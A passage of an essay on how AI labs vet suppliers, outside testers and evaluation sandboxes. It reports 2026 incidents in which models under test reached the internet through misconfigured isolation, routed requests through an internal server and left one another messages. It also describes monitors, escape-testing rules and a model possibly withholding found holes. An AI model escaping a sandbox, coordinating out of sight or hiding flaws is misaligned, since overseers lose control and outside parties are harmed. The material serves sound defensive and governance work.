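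A lab should therefore read the report, not just ask whether one exists. The useful parts are the list of systems it covers, the exceptions the auditor found, and the tasks the supplier expects the customer to do. ISO 27001, another common standard, does lead to a certificate, but the certificate has the same limits. It mainly shows that the supplier has an organised way of managing security risks.

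### Checking the work

Besides using hidden check tasks and private test sets, a lab can pay a second firm to redo a small random sample of the first firm's work. Redoing 5% adds roughly 5% to the bill, which is cheap if the lab would otherwise have to take the work on trust.

Evaluators use hidden tests on the labs as well. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. Suppose a model solves 80% of 200 shared tasks and 70% of 200 equally hard private ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time, so the model has probably seen some of the shared tasks in training. SecureBio also puts canary strings, which are unusual sequences of characters, in its tests. A developer can search for these strings in training data, and a model should not be able to recite them.

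These checks examine finished results, so they reveal little about the conditions in which a supplier produced them. Those conditions caused the trouble in the hacking tests of 2026. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). He said that Irregular fixed the mistake the same day. Nobody had noticed it for about six months, which is a strong argument for labs to inspect a supplier's test conditions as well as its results.

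### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

On 31 August 2026 Anthropic published rules for every organisation that tests its pre-release models with weaker safeguards against hacking. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has resumed outside hacking tests under the new rules and says it also follows them internally.

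By default, the model has no internet access during a test. The test runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model. The keys for that connection are kept outside the sandbox, where the model can't read them. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they could reliably detect and stop the model if it went beyond the limits of the test.

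The tester has to check this set-up before every evaluation. The tester also asks the model to look for holes in it, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape. People watch closely, the internet stays off, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. The model is told to stop and report the escape if it gets out.

A simple attempt to reach an outside address would have exposed Irregular's mistake, but not the flaw at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its sandboxes could reach an internal server that stored software packages, and that server could reach the internet. The models got the server to send requests for them. An automated attacker might find such a route in advance. But a report of no holes is weaker evidence than a report of a hole, because the attacking model may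 have missed one or withheld it.

Testers must also confirm that each exercise is solvable in principle. The best support for this rule comes from OpenAI's data. Its test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the models discussed on a message board they had improvised to share their discoveries. Some of that gap may arise because models spend longer on hard tasks and so have more to discuss. The rule is hard to follow when testing whether a model can do something that nobody has done before, so giving the model a reliable way to give up matters even more in those tests.

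The tester has to state the scope in every prompt, including the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. The limits must be phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network is misconfigured, the instruction still makes sense, but the statement is false and gives the model a reason to think that a real company it finds must be part of the exercise. The evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's replays, clear instructions worked more reliably on Opus 4.7 than on Mythos 5.

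Finally, a monitor has to track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test. It can be another model or a set of fixed rules, as long as it has the test's scope to check against. If the run goes outside that scope, the monitor ends it and alerts a person. Anthropic's internal version blocks the action before it happens. The UK institute's quick response to its alert suggests that live monitoring helps. It is less clear how often these monitors miss something, especially when the model being tested has information about them.

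The main weakness of the rules is that the tester still does most of the checking, and Anthropic has to trust the result. A lab could fix part of this with a small program that runs on every machine in the test environment. The program would try to contact a server the lab owns, and would also send a code through the permitted connection to prove it had run. If the program reached the server, the network would be open. If neither message arrived, the tester would have skipped the check. The rules also set no deadline for testers to report an incident.

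### OpenAI's review and the lack of a shared standard

On 4 August, OpenAI promised its own review and listed questions it would consider, such as how it spots higher-risk tests, decides on requests for internet access, and learns about incidents. It also planned to bring together national institutes, evaluators and other labs. As of early December, it does not seem to have published the outcome.

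Government guidance has moved faster. In November the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which covers the same kind of test and warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

| | Anthropic's rules | OpenAI's planned review | Australian guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None by default | How to assess requests for it | Consider how agents could misuse it |
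| Credentials | Keys stay outside the sandbox | What to expect of testers | Short-lived and quick to revoke |
| Stopping a test | The monitor ends the run | When to stop | Rehearse the emergency shutdown |
| Incidents | No reporting deadline | A clearer process for notice | Plan the response in advance |
| Status in early December | In use | No published outcome | Advice |

The Australian guidance is probably the closest thing to a shared standard since the incidents, but nobody has to follow it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's earlier *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026) deals mostly with how to run existing automated tests of ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) sets out plans for practices that could later feed into formal standards. The institute said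 it was not trying to impose requirements on developers.

OpenAI has also asked for common rules. It called for shared protocols for reporting incidents in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* in September, and for stronger security standards across the industry in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It could start by publishing its own review. Until the labs agree on common rules, a tester with three customers may have three sets of rules to follow, and could end up building the environment its customers share to the weakest set.

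### Preparing to lose a supplier

A replacement supplier is only useful if the lab has already tried it. The lab can send a tenth of its labelling work to a second firm, so that some of the firm's staff already know the rules. It can run a second moderation filter on a sample of traffic without acting on the results, and use them to choose the filter's thresholds before it has to switch. A replacement identity checker is easier to test, because the lab can try it on its own staff and doesn't need to send it any customer's passport until it has to switch.

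A lab also needs to rehearse cutting a supplier off. It lists every login, key and data feed the supplier has, then switches them all off on a quiet day and times how long that takes. If something breaks, the lab has found a dependence on the supplier that it didn't know about. It is more worrying if any of the supplier's access still works, because the lab left that access off its list. Aqua and LiteLLM both left credentials working that they had meant to revoke, and attackers used them. A rehearsal would have had a good chance of catching both mistakes, although no one has measured how often rehearsals catch such mistakes.

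The lab should decide in advance which features users can access while a supplier's service is unavailable. If the identity checker goes down, it seems reasonable to keep new customers from using the strongest hacking features for a day, but it would be harsh to lock adults out of an ordinary chatbot.

### How many suppliers are too many?

Every extra supplier is one more company that attackers can break into. Suppose each has a 3% chance of a serious breach in a year and the breaches are independent. With *n* suppliers, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.97ⁿ. That is 14% for five suppliers and 46% for 20.

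A lab could set a limit on its total risk from suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 3% chance of a serious breach each year, and the lab will accept a 10% chance of one somewhere. It can then have three suppliers, with a combined risk of 8.7%, but not four. To have 20 suppliers within the same limit, it would have to reduce each one's risk to about 0.5%. The 3% is invented, and no lab knows the true figure for its own suppliers, but the comparison between few and many suppliers holds for any small figure.

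A lab's risk from a supplier breach depends on how likely the breach is and how much of the lab's material the supplier holds. The lab decides how much each supplier holds, and it can divide its material among them or give each one a full copy.

| Suppliers | Chance of at least one breach | Average share of the material exposed, if divided equally | Average share exposed, if each has a full copy |
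|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 14% | 3% | 14% |
| 20 | 46% | 3% | 46% |

Dividing the work among suppliers makes breaches more frequent but smaller, and the average loss stays the same. Giving every supplier a copy of everything is much worse. So a lab with five labelling firms should worry less about how many firms it uses than about whether they all have the complete guidelines.

A lab that relies on a single supplier has nothing to compare its results with, has little power to bargain, and may have to stop work if the supplier does. A supplier's funding and well-known customers don't remove the risk. Irregular raised $80 million in 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery, but its faulty environment affected tests for three labs.

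For most essential jobs, two suppliers seem about right, with one doing most of the work and the other doing enough to stay in practice. Adding the second supplier raises the yearly chance of a breach from 3% to 5.9%, but that supplier holds only a small part of the material. The lab can keep its overall risk of a breach down by dropping suppliers whose work it hardly uses. It should also check that the two suppliers don't depend on the same tools.

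### Finding out without waiting for a call

A lab can require a supplier to report even a suspected breach within 24 hours. If the rule covered only confirmed breaches, a supplier could delay its report by saying that it hasn't confirmed anything yet. The lab should have the same duty to the supplier. Anthropic, for example, took four days to tell Irregular that something was wrong with its tests.

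The contract could also require the supplier to tell each customer whether the same fault affected others, without naming them. In August Irregular told Martin that there were "no current open issues", but wouldn't clarify whether "issues" meant faulty settings or incidents it had yet to disclose, which a customer should be able to find out.

Reporting deadlines don't help with problems the supplier hasn't noticed, and they only push a dishonest supplier to report if the lab might find out some other way, such as from direct access to the supplier's logs. To provide that access, the supplier's systems can send a live copy of their network records to storage that the lab controls and the supplier can't edit.

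But transcripts help only if someone reads them. Anthropic had the transcripts of the Irregular tests all along, but it says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. The attacks were so rare that a small sample would almost certainly miss them.

A lab can also plant decoys, such as a fake password in a document that only one supplier receives, and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. If the alarm goes off, the lab knows that the document has leaked and which supplier had it, whatever the supplier reports. Companies have used such decoys for years. They catch only thieves who try the password, so the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the document hasn't leaked.

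Evaluators need some protection from the lab as well. SecureBio does not let developers redact results to hide poor performance. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's terms for outside assessors, published in September, give labs time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. A delay makes sense when a report describes a working way around a safeguard, but it should have an end date. Otherwise, a lab could keep a finding unpublished by never finishing the repair.

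### When to do the work in-house

A lab that does the work itself doesn't have to trust a supplier at all. The best jobs to keep in-house are those that come up every day, involve very sensitive material, and produce results the lab can check. One example is removing personal details from users' conversations before any contractor sees them. Another is writing the answer keys for hidden check tasks, since a supplier that has the keys can pass any of those checks.

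Rare expertise is expensive to keep in-house. If a lab hires six specialists in hacking tests at $500,000 a year each and releases four models a year, the team costs $750,000 per release. An outside tester that shared the same team among three such labs could break even by charging each one $250,000 per release. These figures are invented, but sharing a team does lower each lab's costs for any skill it needs only part of the time. An outside tester also learns from problems at other labs, which an in-house team may never hear about.

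In-house work is not automatically safer, either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the break-in came out of OpenAI's own tests and that the company had missed several warning signs. In late May, an internal team had seen models leaving one another messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Warnings can fail to get through between two teams in one company as easily as between two companies. Anthropic also found that its models had made use of faulty sandbox settings in its internal tests, though none of these cases led to a break-in elsewhere.

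Work that a lab does in-house is also less independent, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for the large labs, lists independence among the reasons to bring in outsiders. A lab can keep some independence by doing the expensive work itself and having outsiders review it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. That makes sense when few outsiders could afford to repeat the work, although reviewers who don't run the experiment have to take more of it on trust.

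A lab can also have outside assessors work on its premises. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff will work in a secure environment at OpenAI. The programme includes conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods. Working on site means unreleased material can stay on OpenAI's systems, which removes much of the risk of a breach at the assessor. It also gives OpenAI more control over what the assessors see.

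Researchers who spoke to NPR thought OpenAI had kept too much of that control. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders access like an employee's, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Before joining the pilot, Apollo Research had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the lab gives their findings little weight in its decisions.

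A lab should first bring in-house the work that exposes the most private data, and leave judging its own models until last. Even if it can run better hacking tests than any outsider, it may still need someone else to decide whether the results justify a release.
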